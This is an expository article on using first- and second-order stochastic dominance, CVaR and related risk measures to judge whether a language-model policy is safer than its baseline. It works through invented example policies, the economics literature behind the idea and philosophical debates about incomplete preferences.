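# Comparing the Safety of Policies with Stochastic Dominance

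## Policies, harm scores and baselines

Stochastic dominance is a family of rules for ranking uncertain prospects by comparing their whole probability distributions, whereas the more familiar practice is to compare averages. Economists worked out the main rules around 1970 to determine when one investment is better than another for every investor of some broad type. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have applied the rules to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When the prospects are rival versions of a model and the outcomes are degrees of harm, dominance defines exactly what it means for one version to be safer than another. It also leaves many pairs of versions unranked, which is inconvenient in practice but arguably right when each version is better in some respect.

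### Policies and baselines

A policy is a rule for acting under uncertainty. For a robot, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each possible response to each prompt (the text a user submits). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy this way, as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. Because a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly one time and harmfully the next, you can learn little about its safety from a single response.

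The baseline is the policy that other policies are compared against. In work on language models, it is often the model before safety training, and many papers call it the reference policy. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers and has had no further training. Calling a policy safer than its baseline is therefore a relative claim, and the baseline may not be very safe. In that paper's experiments, only about 55 percent of the baseline's responses counted as safe.

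### Costs and cost distributions

A cost is a number that measures how harmful an outcome is, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. In a simulated robot task, designers can count violations, such as moments when the robot touches a hazard. Harm in text is harder to count, so researchers train a cost model to assign a cost to a prompt and response. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the more harmful one, and training adjusts the model until it tends to give that response the higher cost.

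Comparing two responses shows which is more harmful, but not whether either is safe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore also asked annotators to label each response as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model on people's preferences.) Training on these labels pushes the harm score, which the paper calls a cost, above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero marks the boundary between them.

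A policy's cost distribution gives the probabilities of the different costs when a prompt is drawn at random from some collection and the policy samples a response to it. The distribution depends on the collection of prompts as well as on the policy, since the same model will look far more dangerous on questions about explosives than on questions about gardening.

Chittepu and colleagues pool the responses to all prompts into one distribution. Liu and colleagues, who score responses by reward instead of cost, take the worst responses to each prompt separately and then average over prompts. The two procedures can disagree, for example when a policy always gives the same harmful response to a few prompts and the same harmless response to all the others. The pooled distribution then has a bad tail, but the responses to any single prompt do not vary, so the prompt-by-prompt measure equals the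 ordinary average.

### Four policies with ten responses each

To illustrate the remaining definitions, suppose that four policies each produce ten equally likely responses, with costs starting at 0 for a harmless response. The costs, sorted from lowest to highest, are as follows.

| Policy | Sorted costs of ten equally likely responses | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 | 2.8 |
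| Policy A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 2.2 |
| Policy B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 15 | 2.2 |
| Policy C | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 | 2.7 |

Write $C$ for the cost of a random response. The cumulative distribution function gives, for each cost level $c$, the probability that the cost is at or below that level:

$$F(c) = P(C \le c).$$

For the baseline, $F(2) = 0.6$, because six of the ten harm scores are 2 or lower. The chance of a score above 2 is therefore 0.4.

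A quantile answers the reverse question. It starts from a share of outcomes, $q$, and gives the lowest cost that at least this share of outcomes does not exceed:

$$Q(q) = \min\{c : F(c) \ge q\}.$$

For the baseline, $Q(0.6) = 2$ and $Q(0.9) = 6$, so nine responses in ten have a harm score of 6 or less. People in finance call a quantile like this value at risk, or VaR. With ten equally likely outcomes, the sorted list contains every quantile. The first entry is the quantile for any share up to one tenth, the second is for shares above one tenth and up to two tenths, and so on to the worst response. The cumulative distribution and the quantiles contain the same information, so either determines the mean, which is the average of all the quantiles, $\int_0^1 Q(q)\,dq$.

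### Three meanings of "safer"

Policies A and B both have a mean harm score of 2.2, below the baseline's 2.8, so the mean gives no reason to choose one over the other. But their scores are distributed differently. When each policy's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, B's score is no higher than A's at each of the first nine positions, and B's total over those nine is 7 lower. At the last position B scores 15 and A scores 8, which cancels that difference. Someone who cares about the typical response has reason to prefer B, half of whose responses do no harm, while someone who cares about the worst response has reason to prefer A.

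Liu and colleagues describe the general problem that highly safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average. In a cost model like that of Dai and colleagues, safe responses have negative costs, so a policy that becomes even more cautious on harmless questions lowers its average cost and makes room under any fixed limit for a few very harmful answers. This follows from arithmetic, but how often trained policies behave like B is an empirical question.

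Tetteh and Fleming (2026) present evidence from simulated robots in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They start with an invented policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes (complete runs of a task) and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below their limit of 25, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes is 100. A training method that penalises only the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the limit would treat this policy exactly like one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

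They then tested policies from five standard training algorithms on navigation tasks, running 100 episodes for each trained policy. One algorithm showed the pattern in their title on one task, where its mean cost was 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 139. In the other eight combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the mean also exceeded the limit. The policies that stayed within the mean limit performed the task badly.

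The results for two other algorithms on the same task are perhaps more telling. Their mean costs were nearly equal, at 52 and 55, but the worst tenth of their costs averaged 134 and 229, a difference that the means don't show. These figures average over only three or four training runs per algorithm, so their exact size deserves little weight.

The word "safer" can therefore make at least three claims, and they come apart even in the small example:

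- **Less harm on average.** The policy has a lower mean cost than the baseline. A, B and C all meet this condition, C only just.
- **Less harm in the worst cases.** The costliest responses of the policy are less costly than the costliest responses of the baseline. A and C meet this condition, with worst costs of 8 and 7 against the baseline's 9. B fails it, with 15.
- **Less harm at every level.** Whatever cost level one picks, the policy is no more likely than the baseline to exceed it. Only A meets this condition.

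Policy C does not meet the standard of less harm at every level. The baseline gives a completely harmless response two times in ten and C never does, so C is more likely than the baseline to exceed a harm score of 0. One could still reasonably call C safer if a score of 1 is trivial and a score of 9 is disastrous, but that requires a judgement about how much different harms matter. The claim of less harm at every level requires no such judgement. It is also the strongest of the three claims, because wherever it holds, the mean and the worst cases are at least as good too. The claim of less harm in the worst cases is vague until one specifies how many responses count as the worst. The usual way to make it precise is to choose what share of responses counts as the worst and average their harm scores. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

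### Which way the comparison runs

Lower cost is better throughout, so "A dominates B" means that A has the lower-cost distribution. The economics literature uses the opposite orientation because economists rank gains. *Riskiness*, an introductory account from the History of Economic Thought website, compares distributions of wealth and returns, so the better distribution has the lower cumulative curve, with less probability on small amounts. With costs, the better distribution has the higher curve because more of its probability is on small amounts. For instance, at a cost of 1, policy A's curve is at 0.5 and the baseline's is at 0.4.

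Papers on language models use different conventions. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, rescale every measure so that larger is better and then follow the economists' convention. Liu and colleagues use rewards, so the worst outcomes are in the lower tail, and they note that using costs, with the worst outcomes in the upper tail, is equivalent.

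Chittepu and colleagues use the reverse of the convention adopted here. They keep the economists' definition, under which the distribution with the larger values dominates, and apply it to costs, so the dominating policy is the more harmful one. The aim of safety training, in their notation, is for the baseline to dominate the new policy. In the example, they would write that the baseline dominates A, while we write that A dominates the baseline. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, and swapping the two names converts one into the other.

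### From investments to language models

Expected utility theory says that a person facing two gambles should choose the one with the higher expected utility, where a utility function expresses how much each outcome is worth to that person. But nobody can observe another person's utility function, which makes the theory hard to apply. Economists used dominance to get round this difficulty, asking when everyone in a large class of people would make the same choice. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) credits this approach to Hadar and Russell and, independently, to Hanoch and Levy, all writing in 1969. It notes that the approach was distinctive in restricting the class of decision-makers while letting the probability distributions take any shape.

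A year later, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked in *Increasing Risk* when one random quantity is "more variable" than another. One of their candidate answers was that the more variable quantity equals the other plus noise. They chiefly considered gambles with equal means, as policies A and B have. Grant and Quiggin (2005) credit these three pairs of authors with independently discovering second-order dominance, the form of the relation that suits people who dislike risk.

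*Riskiness* traces one of the central proofs in stochastic dominance to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in the 1930s, and Haim Levy's survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* dates the earliest use of dominance in some form to 1932. According to Levy, systematic development began only in 1969–70, after which the idea spread through finance, agriculture, marketing and operations research.

A second line of work came from finance and concerned single numbers that summarise risk. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out the conditions that such a number should satisfy to be what they called coherent. In 2002 Acerbi described the spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of a loss and give the worse ones at least as much weight as the better ones. The following year Dentcheva and Ruszczyński studied optimisation problems in which the solution must dominate a fixed benchmark.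 A baseline policy later played much the same role as that benchmark.

Researchers applied both lines of work to language models in October 2023. Dai and colleagues trained a model to be as helpful as possible under a limit on its average cost. They brought explicit costs into the field but still measured safety by the mean. Nitsure and colleagues used first- and second-order dominance to rank existing models, partly on how toxic their outputs were. They borrowed the idea of a portfolio from finance to combine several measures into one score.

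*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used dominance to train models, where earlier work had used it to rank them. It trained models so that the reward distribution of preferred responses dominates that of rejected ones, and it did not consider harm separately from reward. In 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and others returned to the limit on average cost and added a statistical guarantee that a model meets it. In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues replaced the average with a training objective that compares a policy's entire cost distribution with that of its baseline. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues continued to focus on the worst share of responses, but trained a single model that lets users choose the size of that share each time they use it.

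## First-order dominance at every level of harm

A policy first-order dominates the baseline if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely than the baseline to exceed that level. The dominance is strict if the policy is also less likely to exceed at least one level. Philosophers still cite *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (Quirk and Saposnik, 1962) for this criterion. *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) presents it alongside the second-order rule, which ranks more pairs of policies.

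### Four forms of one condition

The cost of a random response is $C_A$ under policy A and $C_0$ under the baseline. These costs have cumulative distribution functions $F_A$ and $F_0$ and quantile functions $Q_A$ and $Q_0$. The definition has four equivalent forms.

| Form | Condition for A to dominate the baseline |
|---|---|
| Cost levels | $F_A(c) \ge F_0(c)$ for every cost $c$ |
| Quantiles | $Q_A(q) \le Q_0(q)$ for every share $q$ between 0 and 1 |
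| Agreement | $E[h(C_A)] \le E[h(C_0)]$ for every function $h$ that never falls as cost rises |
| Coupling | Some pair $X, Y$ has the same distributions as $C_A$ and $C_0$, with $X \le Y$ in every case |

In the agreement form, $h(c)$ is how bad a particular person considers a cost of $c$. The only restriction is that a higher cost never counts as better, so $h$ can describe people who dislike risk, people who enjoy it, and people who care only whether the cost passes some threshold. If A dominates the baseline, none of them has a reason to prefer the baseline.

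A coupling pairs the outcomes of two distributions without changing either distribution. The coupling form of first-order dominance requires at least one coupling in which A's outcome is never worse than the outcome paired with it.

To prove that the forms are equivalent, it is enough to show that each implies the next and the last implies the first. The proof starts with the cost-level form, in which A's curve is at least as high as the baseline's at every cost. The quantile $Q_0(q)$ is the lowest cost at which the baseline's curve reaches $q$. A's curve has also reached $q$ by that cost, so $Q_A(q) \le Q_0(q)$, which is the quantile form.

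Next, build a coupling from the quantiles. Draw a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and set

$$X = Q_A(U), \qquad Y = Q_0(U).$$

By the definition of a quantile, $Q_A(U) \le c$ exactly when $U \le F_A(c)$. Since $U$ is uniform, this happens with probability $F_A(c)$, so $X$ has A's distribution. By the same reasoning, $Y$ has the baseline's distribution. A's quantiles are never higher than the baseline's, so $X \le Y$ for every value of $U$.

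If $X \le Y$ in every case, then $h(X) \le h(Y)$ in every case for any nondecreasing function $h$, and the averages keep that order whenever they exist. One such function equals 1 for costs above $c$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of exceeding $c$, so A is no more likely than the other policy to exceed $c$. This holds for every $c$, so the conditions are equivalent.

### The example policies

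For ten equally likely responses, the quantile coupling pairs the two sorted lists of costs position by position. Policy A's cost equals the baseline's at four positions and is 1 lower at the other six, so A dominates. The table lists how many of the ten responses exceed each cost level, which is another way to check dominance.

| Cost above | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
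| Baseline | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy C | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has the lowest entries in the left half of the table, but its worst response makes it fail in the last column. A person who regards any harm above level 9 as a catastrophe and everything below as tolerable would keep the baseline. C fails at levels 0 and 1, so a person who counts only whether a response does any harm would also keep the baseline.

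Both policies have lower means than the baseline, but they do not both dominate it, so a lower mean does not imply dominance. A large advantage at some levels of harm also cannot make up for a small shortfall at another, although the size of the shortfall can be measured.

### Better in every state of the world

Statewise dominance is stricter because it requires one option to do at least as well as another in every state of the world, where a state resolves all uncertainty. Suppose the roll of a fair die determines the costs of three options, R, S and T.

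| Die shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of R | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

R statewise dominates S because its cost is never higher than S's and is lower when the die shows 3. T does not statewise dominate S, because its cost is higher than S's on a 4, 5 or 6, but it does first-order dominate S. Both have a 50% chance of a cost above 1, but S's cost is always above 0, while T has only a 50% chance of a cost above 0.

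Neither R nor T first-order dominates the other, because T is more likely to cause no harm but R is less likely to cause a harm of 2. T's lower mean harm (1 against 4/3) does not change this.

For a language model, the state includes the prompt and the random draws that pick the response. First-order dominance allows the new policy to answer some prompts more harmfully than the baseline, provided that it makes up for this on other prompts at the same levels of harm. The coupling in the definition pairs outcomes by rank, so it may pair a dangerous answer to one prompt with a dangerous answer to a different prompt. Reading "never does worse" as a promise about each prompt confuses first-order dominance with statewise dominance.

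### What follows for means, quantiles and risk measures

If A dominates the baseline, its mean is no higher, as the choice $h(c) = c$ shows, and under strict dominance a finite mean is strictly lower. Its quantiles are no higher either, by the quantile form. The coupling extends this to a much larger family. Take any risk measure $\rho$ that depends only on the distribution of costs and never falls when costs rise in every case. Then

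$$\rho(C_A) = \rho(X) \le \rho(Y) = \rho(C_0).$$

The two equalities hold because each pair has the same distribution, and the inequality holds because $X$ never exceeds $Y$. Conditional value at risk belongs to this family for any chosen share of worst outcomes. An evaluator who has established first-order dominance therefore need not argue about which of these measures is right. The converse also holds. If A is no worse than the alternative on every measure in the family, then A dominates, because the probability of exceeding a given cost is itself one of these measures.

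Some familiar measures fall outside the family. One is the mean cost plus twice the standard deviation, which penalises spread even when it comes from unusually harmless responses. A policy that always has a cost of 1 scores 1. A policy that has a cost of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is worse, even though its cost is never higher.

### The argument from dominance to "safer"

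The claim that A is safer follows from this mathematics only with two further premises. Jeffrey Sanford Russell states both in general terms in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. The first, which he calls Stochasticism, is that two options with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good. The second is that one option is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. Applied to safety, the premises are that only the distribution of harm matters and that more harm is worse.

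The die example shows how they combine. Swapping the halves of T gives an option that causes a harm of 2 on the low numbers and 0 on the high ones. This option never causes more harm than S and sometimes causes less, so it is better than S because more harm is worse. T has the same distribution as the swapped option, so it is equally good and therefore also better than S. The argument works in general because the quantile coupling guarantees that such a rearrangement exists for every dominating pair.

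Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, adds an informal argument. If someone defends the dominated option by pointing to something good about it, the dominating option is at least as likely to be at least that good. If they instead point to something bad about the dominating option, the dominated option is at least as likely to be at least that bad. This leaves nothing that could justify choosing the dominated option. So if policy A dominates the baseline, any objection that A might do a given amount of harm applies at least as strongly to the baseline.

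Few principles of choice have such wide support. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) uses the same two ideas and notes that virtually every model of preference in decision theory and behavioural economics satisfies them. Expected utility theory does so by the agreement form, but so do its main rivals. Rank-dependent theories let people give extra weight to outcomes because of their rank, for example to the worst tenth. In terms of cost, such a theory scores a policy by

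$$\int_0^1 h(Q(q))\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ are never negative. If none of A's quantiles is higher than the baseline's, no choice of weights can give A the higher score. Expected utility is the case of equal weights.

Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that violates dominance, and names Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory as examples that satisfy it. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, did allow violations, and Tarsney reports that cumulative prospect theory replaced it largely for that reason.

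Wide support is not proof, of course, and both premises have critics.

### Who is harmed, and in which state

First-order dominance compares only the distribution of harm, so it ignores who is harmed. Suppose that half of a model's users are adults and half are teenagers. The baseline's responses have a harm score of 4 for adults and 2 for teenagers, and a new policy's have a score of 1 for adults and 4 for teenagers. Over all users, the new policy's scores are 1 and 4 in equal shares, against the baseline's 2 and 4, so the new policy dominates even though the score for teenagers has doubled.

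Tarsney defends the premise by arguing that the value assigned to an outcome should already include everything that matters about it. If it matters whether a loss comes with heads or with tails, the two losses are different outcomes and should have different values. In the example, an evaluator who thinks harm to teenagers is worse should give it a higher harm score, and one policy may then no longer dominate the other.

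This reply is good but incomplete. It depends on the cost model, which may receive only a prompt and a response, with no information about the user. It also doesn't answer a different objection, that nobody's safety should be traded for anybody else's. That objection is about how each group fares relative to the baseline, which we can express by comparing the distributions for each group separately, but not by assigning a cost to a single response.

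Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, gives a reason to think such a comparison would be enough. Under some moral theories, including certain forms of egalitarianism, people should sometimes avoid the act that is expectedly best for everybody because of how the outcomes might be distributed. Hare argues that these theories are mistaken, because it is fine to act in the expected interests of one individual, and many dealings with individuals can together make up a dealing with a group. If he is right, it no longer matters who is harmed in which state once every person's own prospects have improved. However, dominance over the pooled responses does not guarantee that every person's prospects have improved.

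### Harms that resist ranking

To say that more harm is worse, we need to know which of two outcomes is more harmful. A cost score ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, though the numbers may not track harm. People's preferences can leave some outcomes unranked. For example, an evaluator may be unable to rank a leak of medical records against dangerous dietary advice, and making one of them slightly milder may not make them easier to rank. The two harms are then not equal, because if they were, any small improvement would break the tie.

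Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, used such gaps to build the puzzle now known as opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with someone who has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, even if one career pays a dollar more. A fair coin decides the career.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
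| Sweetened gamble | Poet, $1 more | Lawyer, $1 more |

The sweetened gamble offers the same chances of slightly better versions of the same careers, so it dominates the unsweetened one. But if the coin lands heads, this person does not prefer the better-paid poet's life to the lawyer's, and if it lands tails, they do not prefer the better-paid lawyer's life to the poet's. They know in advance that the sweetened gamble will not give them a life they prefer to the one they would otherwise get, so it is unclear why they must prefer that gamble.

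Those who think they need not do so rely on a state-by-state principle. If there is no state in which you would prefer the second option's outcome to the first's, you may choose the first. One motive is deference to your better-informed self, who would know how the coin landed and would have no preference. A review of *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the same idea applies to rescues. Someone may have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. On the deferential view, they may still have no preference when they cannot tell which person is in which position. If so, it matters which person would be saved in which state, and the premise that only the distribution matters is false.

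One reply to this challenge is Hare's own argument for the sweetened gamble, which is the same argument that worked for the die. If the coin is reversed, so that heads brings the better-paid lawyer's life and tails the better-paid poet's, the reversed gamble is better than the original in both states. Hare adds that nobody should care which side of a fair coin brings which prize. A critic can answer that they do care about this when their preferences are incomplete, so the argument restates the disagreement more than it resolves it.

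Francis and Gustafsson argue against the motive for deference. If you can choose either a treat if a fair coin lands heads or the same treat if it lands tails, you should be indifferent now. Yet you know that you won't be indifferent once you are fully informed, since one choice will have won and the other lost. So knowing that full information would give you an attitude does not always justify adopting it now, and defenders of deference have to explain why a lack of preference should be an exception.

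They also look at the reasons behind the preferences. The poet's life is more fulfilling, but each gamble gives an even chance of it, so fulfilment is no reason to prefer either gamble. The lawyer's life pays better, and each gamble gives an even chance of that too, but the sweetened gamble adds a dollar in both states. Since everything else balances, the extra money is a reason to prefer the sweetened gamble. This seems to be the most persuasive reply. It explains the preference without assuming that the careers can be ranked, and it also applies to harm. If two policies carry the same risks of a leak and of dangerous advice, but one makes both slightly milder, there is a reason to prefer that policy and none to prefer the other.

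Their formal argument begins with cases that contain no gap. A person is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if they do not care which prize comes with heads and which with tails. Presumably everyone is coin-flip indifferent between an apple and a dose of poison, and between an orange and a dose of poison, since the poison is worse in every respect. Francis and Gustafsson prove that anyone with these attitudes is also coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if they cannot rank them. The rest of the argument for preferring the sweetened gamble follows Hare's.

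The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and satisfy the sure-thing principle, which lets one ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. Supporters of rank-dependent theories accept dominance for ordinary costs, but because they reject the sure-thing principle, they cannot use this proof to extend dominance to incomplete preferences.

The state-by-state principle also has awkward consequences. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman imagines Mira, who likes marbles and matchsticks, has no general rate of exchange between them, and is neutral about risk. In one game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails.

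On average, the matchstick game is worth nothing to Mira and the marble game is worth one marble, so by that measure she should prefer the marble game. But she plausibly has no preference between the two losses or between the two gains, so the state-by-state principle lets her choose the matchstick game. The principle therefore conflicts with a standard way of valuing each game on its own. Each game involves only one kind of object, so no gap in her preferences arises within it.

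Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* examines the related principle that if one option never does worse than another, you should not prefer the other. Doody argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) concludes that you should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. The debate is still open, but critics who reject dominance here must also give up other principles.

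Gaps cause a second, more technical problem. Russell shows that the cost-level form can hold when the coupling form doesn't, or the reverse. In his example, Inga wants good espresso and a relaxed atmosphere, and cannot rank one against the other. One café gives her both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, so she gets neither. The other always gives her at least one: both, only the espresso, or only the atmosphere, each with probability 1/3.

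The threshold test compares the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome at the two cafés. The chance of doing at least as well as espresso alone is 2/3 at either café, and the same is true of atmosphere alone. The chance of getting both is higher at the unreliable café, so it passes the test at every outcome. But only the unreliable café ever leaves her with neither, so under every coupling it is sometimes worse than the other café. If getting neither is bad enough, she should avoid the unreliable café.

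Russell avoids the problem by defining dominance by the coupling, which keeps the argument from the two premises intact. All four forms agree when there is a single cost score, but the problem can arise when an evaluator scores several categories of harm separately and declines to weigh them against one another. That evaluator must also check combined standards, such as the chance of avoiding harm in at least one category, much as Inga should have asked how often each café would give her at least one thing she wanted.

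### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

Even with a single score, dominance gives only a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs of policies but not others. Of the six pairs formed by the four example policies, it ranks only A and the baseline. Between A and B, one has better typical responses and the other has a better worst response. A is better than C at low costs, but C's worst cost is 7 and A's is 8.

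Under the agreement form, two policies are unranked exactly when some people who prefer less harm would choose one and others would choose the other. According to Tarsney, a person can prefer one option to another without breaking the standard axioms of expected utility if and only if the second does not dominate the first. When neither policy dominates, any ranking therefore requires a further judgement about how much different harms matter. Leaving A and B unranked seems honest. Calling B safer in a safety report because its typical response is milder would hide a judgement that readers might not share.

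Requiring first-order dominance is harder to defend in other cases. A policy that does no harm in 999,999 responses out of a million, but has a harm score of 9.5 in the remaining one, does not dominate the baseline, whose scores never exceed 9. Someone would keep the baseline only if they cared more about a one-in-a-million chance of slightly exceeding its worst score than about the harm the baseline does in eight responses out of ten.

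In a comparable example from Tarsney, dominance does not require anyone to prefer an even chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51 percent chance of saving ten. He responds by adding the uncertainty people already have about everything else. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) confirms that, with enough independent background risk, an option with a better mean can first-order dominate the alternative.

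How much the gaps matter also depends on how the test is used. A developer who must show that a new policy dominates the baseline will reject B, C and the million-response policy. Tarsney proposes dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, on which any option is permissible unless another dominates it. Under that rule, if A were not an option, B, C and the baseline would all be permissible, although B's worst response is far more harmful than anything the baseline produces. The developer's stricter requirement is better suited to safety because it counts doubtful cases against the new policy, but it also blocks some policies that almost everyone would call safer.

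Both problems arise because the test requires agreement from everyone who prefers less harm, however strange their attitude to its severity. The person who rejects C because it never achieves a cost of 0 cares a great deal about the difference between 0 and 1 and not at all about the difference between 7 and 9. It is reasonable to question whether a safety standard should require that person's agreement.

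## Second-order dominance and average harm in the tail

Second-order dominance requires agreement only from risk-averse people, meaning those to whom each further unit of harm matters at least as much as the one before. The person who minds the difference between 0 and 1 but not between 7 and 9 is not risk-averse in this sense, so their objection to policy C no longer counts. Policy C therefore dominates the baseline, but policy B still does not.

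### Excess harm, tail averages and agreement

Choose a threshold $t$ and count only the part of each cost that lies above it, as an insurer does when the customer pays the first part of every loss. Policy A second-order dominates the baseline if its expected excess is no higher at any threshold:

$$E[\max(C_A - t, 0)] \le E[\max(C_0 - t, 0)] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Guan, Huang and Wang call this relation the increasing convex order in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024), and note that actuaries know it as the stop-loss order.

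An equivalent definition compares averages over the worst outcomes. The conditional value at risk for the worst share $s$ is the average of the quantiles in that share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s(C) = \frac{1}{s}\int_{1-s}^{1} Q(q)\,dq.$$

A dominates if its CVaR is no higher than the baseline's for every share $s$. At $s = 1$ this compares the means, and as $s$ approaches 0 it compares the worst costs. Many papers label CVaR by the share they leave out, so their "90% CVaR" is the average over the worst tenth.

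The baseline's worst fifth consists of costs 9 and 6, so its CVaR is 7.5. The worst 15% consists of the worst response and half of the next one, so its CVaR is (9 + 3)/1.5 = 8. Two easy mistakes are to average every cost of 6 or more, which gives 7.5, or only the costs above 6, which gives 9. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the correct calculation as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile. The result is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of everything beyond it, here one third of 6 plus two thirds of 9.

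The two definitions agree because of a single inequality. For any share $s$ and threshold $t$,

$$s\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_s(C) - t) = \int_{1-s}^{1} (Q(q) - t)\,dq \le E[\max(C - t, 0)].$$

The integral covers only the worst share and subtracts something for any quantile below $t$. The right-hand side covers every quantile above $t$ and subtracts nothing. The two are equal when the share contains exactly the quantiles above $t$, so the expected excess is the largest value that the left-hand side can take. Rearranging for a fixed share gives

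$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \tfrac{1}{s}E[\max(C - t, 0)] \right\}.$$

If A's expected excess is no higher at any threshold, this minimum cannot be higher either, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2002) established this quantile form of the order for general distributions, stated in terms of gains. The minimum formula comes from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which uses it to calculate CVaR without first finding the quantile. For the baseline's worst fifth, thresholds of 3 and 7 both give 8, and any threshold from 4 to 6 gives the minimum, 7.5.

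Under the third definition, which concerns agreement, A dominates if $E[h(C_A)] \le E[h(C_0)]$ for every function $h$ that never falls and is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as cost rises. Each excess function $\max(c - t, 0)$ has this shape. Conversely, on a bounded scale of costs, adding up excess functions with positive weights produces any such $h$, apart from a constant. The inequality therefore holds for every $h$ if it holds for every excess function. A rising straight line is also such an $h$, so risk-neutral people accept every second-order ranking too.

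All this assumes that the average cost is finite. A bounded harm score guarantees that, but the average may not be finite for costs such as money lost in a disaster. The version of this relation for equal means is called the convex order. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) shows that two widely used definitions of the convex order are not equivalent when the mean is infinite.

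### The example policies

With ten equally likely responses per policy, the CVaR test reduces to comparing the sum of the $k$ highest costs under each policy, for each $k$ from 1 to 10. Dividing a sum by $k$ gives the CVaR for the worst $k$ tenths of responses. Shares between two tenths need no separate check because the sums change linearly between them.

| Worst responses added up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
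|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Policy A | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Policy B | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Policy C | 7 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

C's sum is below the baseline's in every column, so C dominates the baseline in second order, although it fails the first-order test because it never gives a harmless response. B does not dominate because its worst tenth averages 15 against the baseline's 9, even though its sums are lower from the fourth column on. A also dominates the baseline in second order, because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance.

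A also dominates B, a pair that first-order dominance left unranked. Their means are equal, but A's sums are lower until the seventh column. Second-order dominance thus ranks three of the six pairs, compared with one for first-order dominance. A and C remain unranked because A has the lower mean and C has the lower worst cost.

### Riskier and more harmful

A and B do the same harm on average, so B is worse only because it is riskier. Rothschild and Stiglitz made this idea precise with the mean-preserving spread, a change that moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. For example, we can lower the cost of 5 in A's list to 3 and raise the cost of 8 to 10. Further steps lower the 3 to 2, both 2s to 1 and both 1s to 0, each time adding the amount removed to the worst cost. These steps bring the worst cost to 15 and turn A's list into B's.

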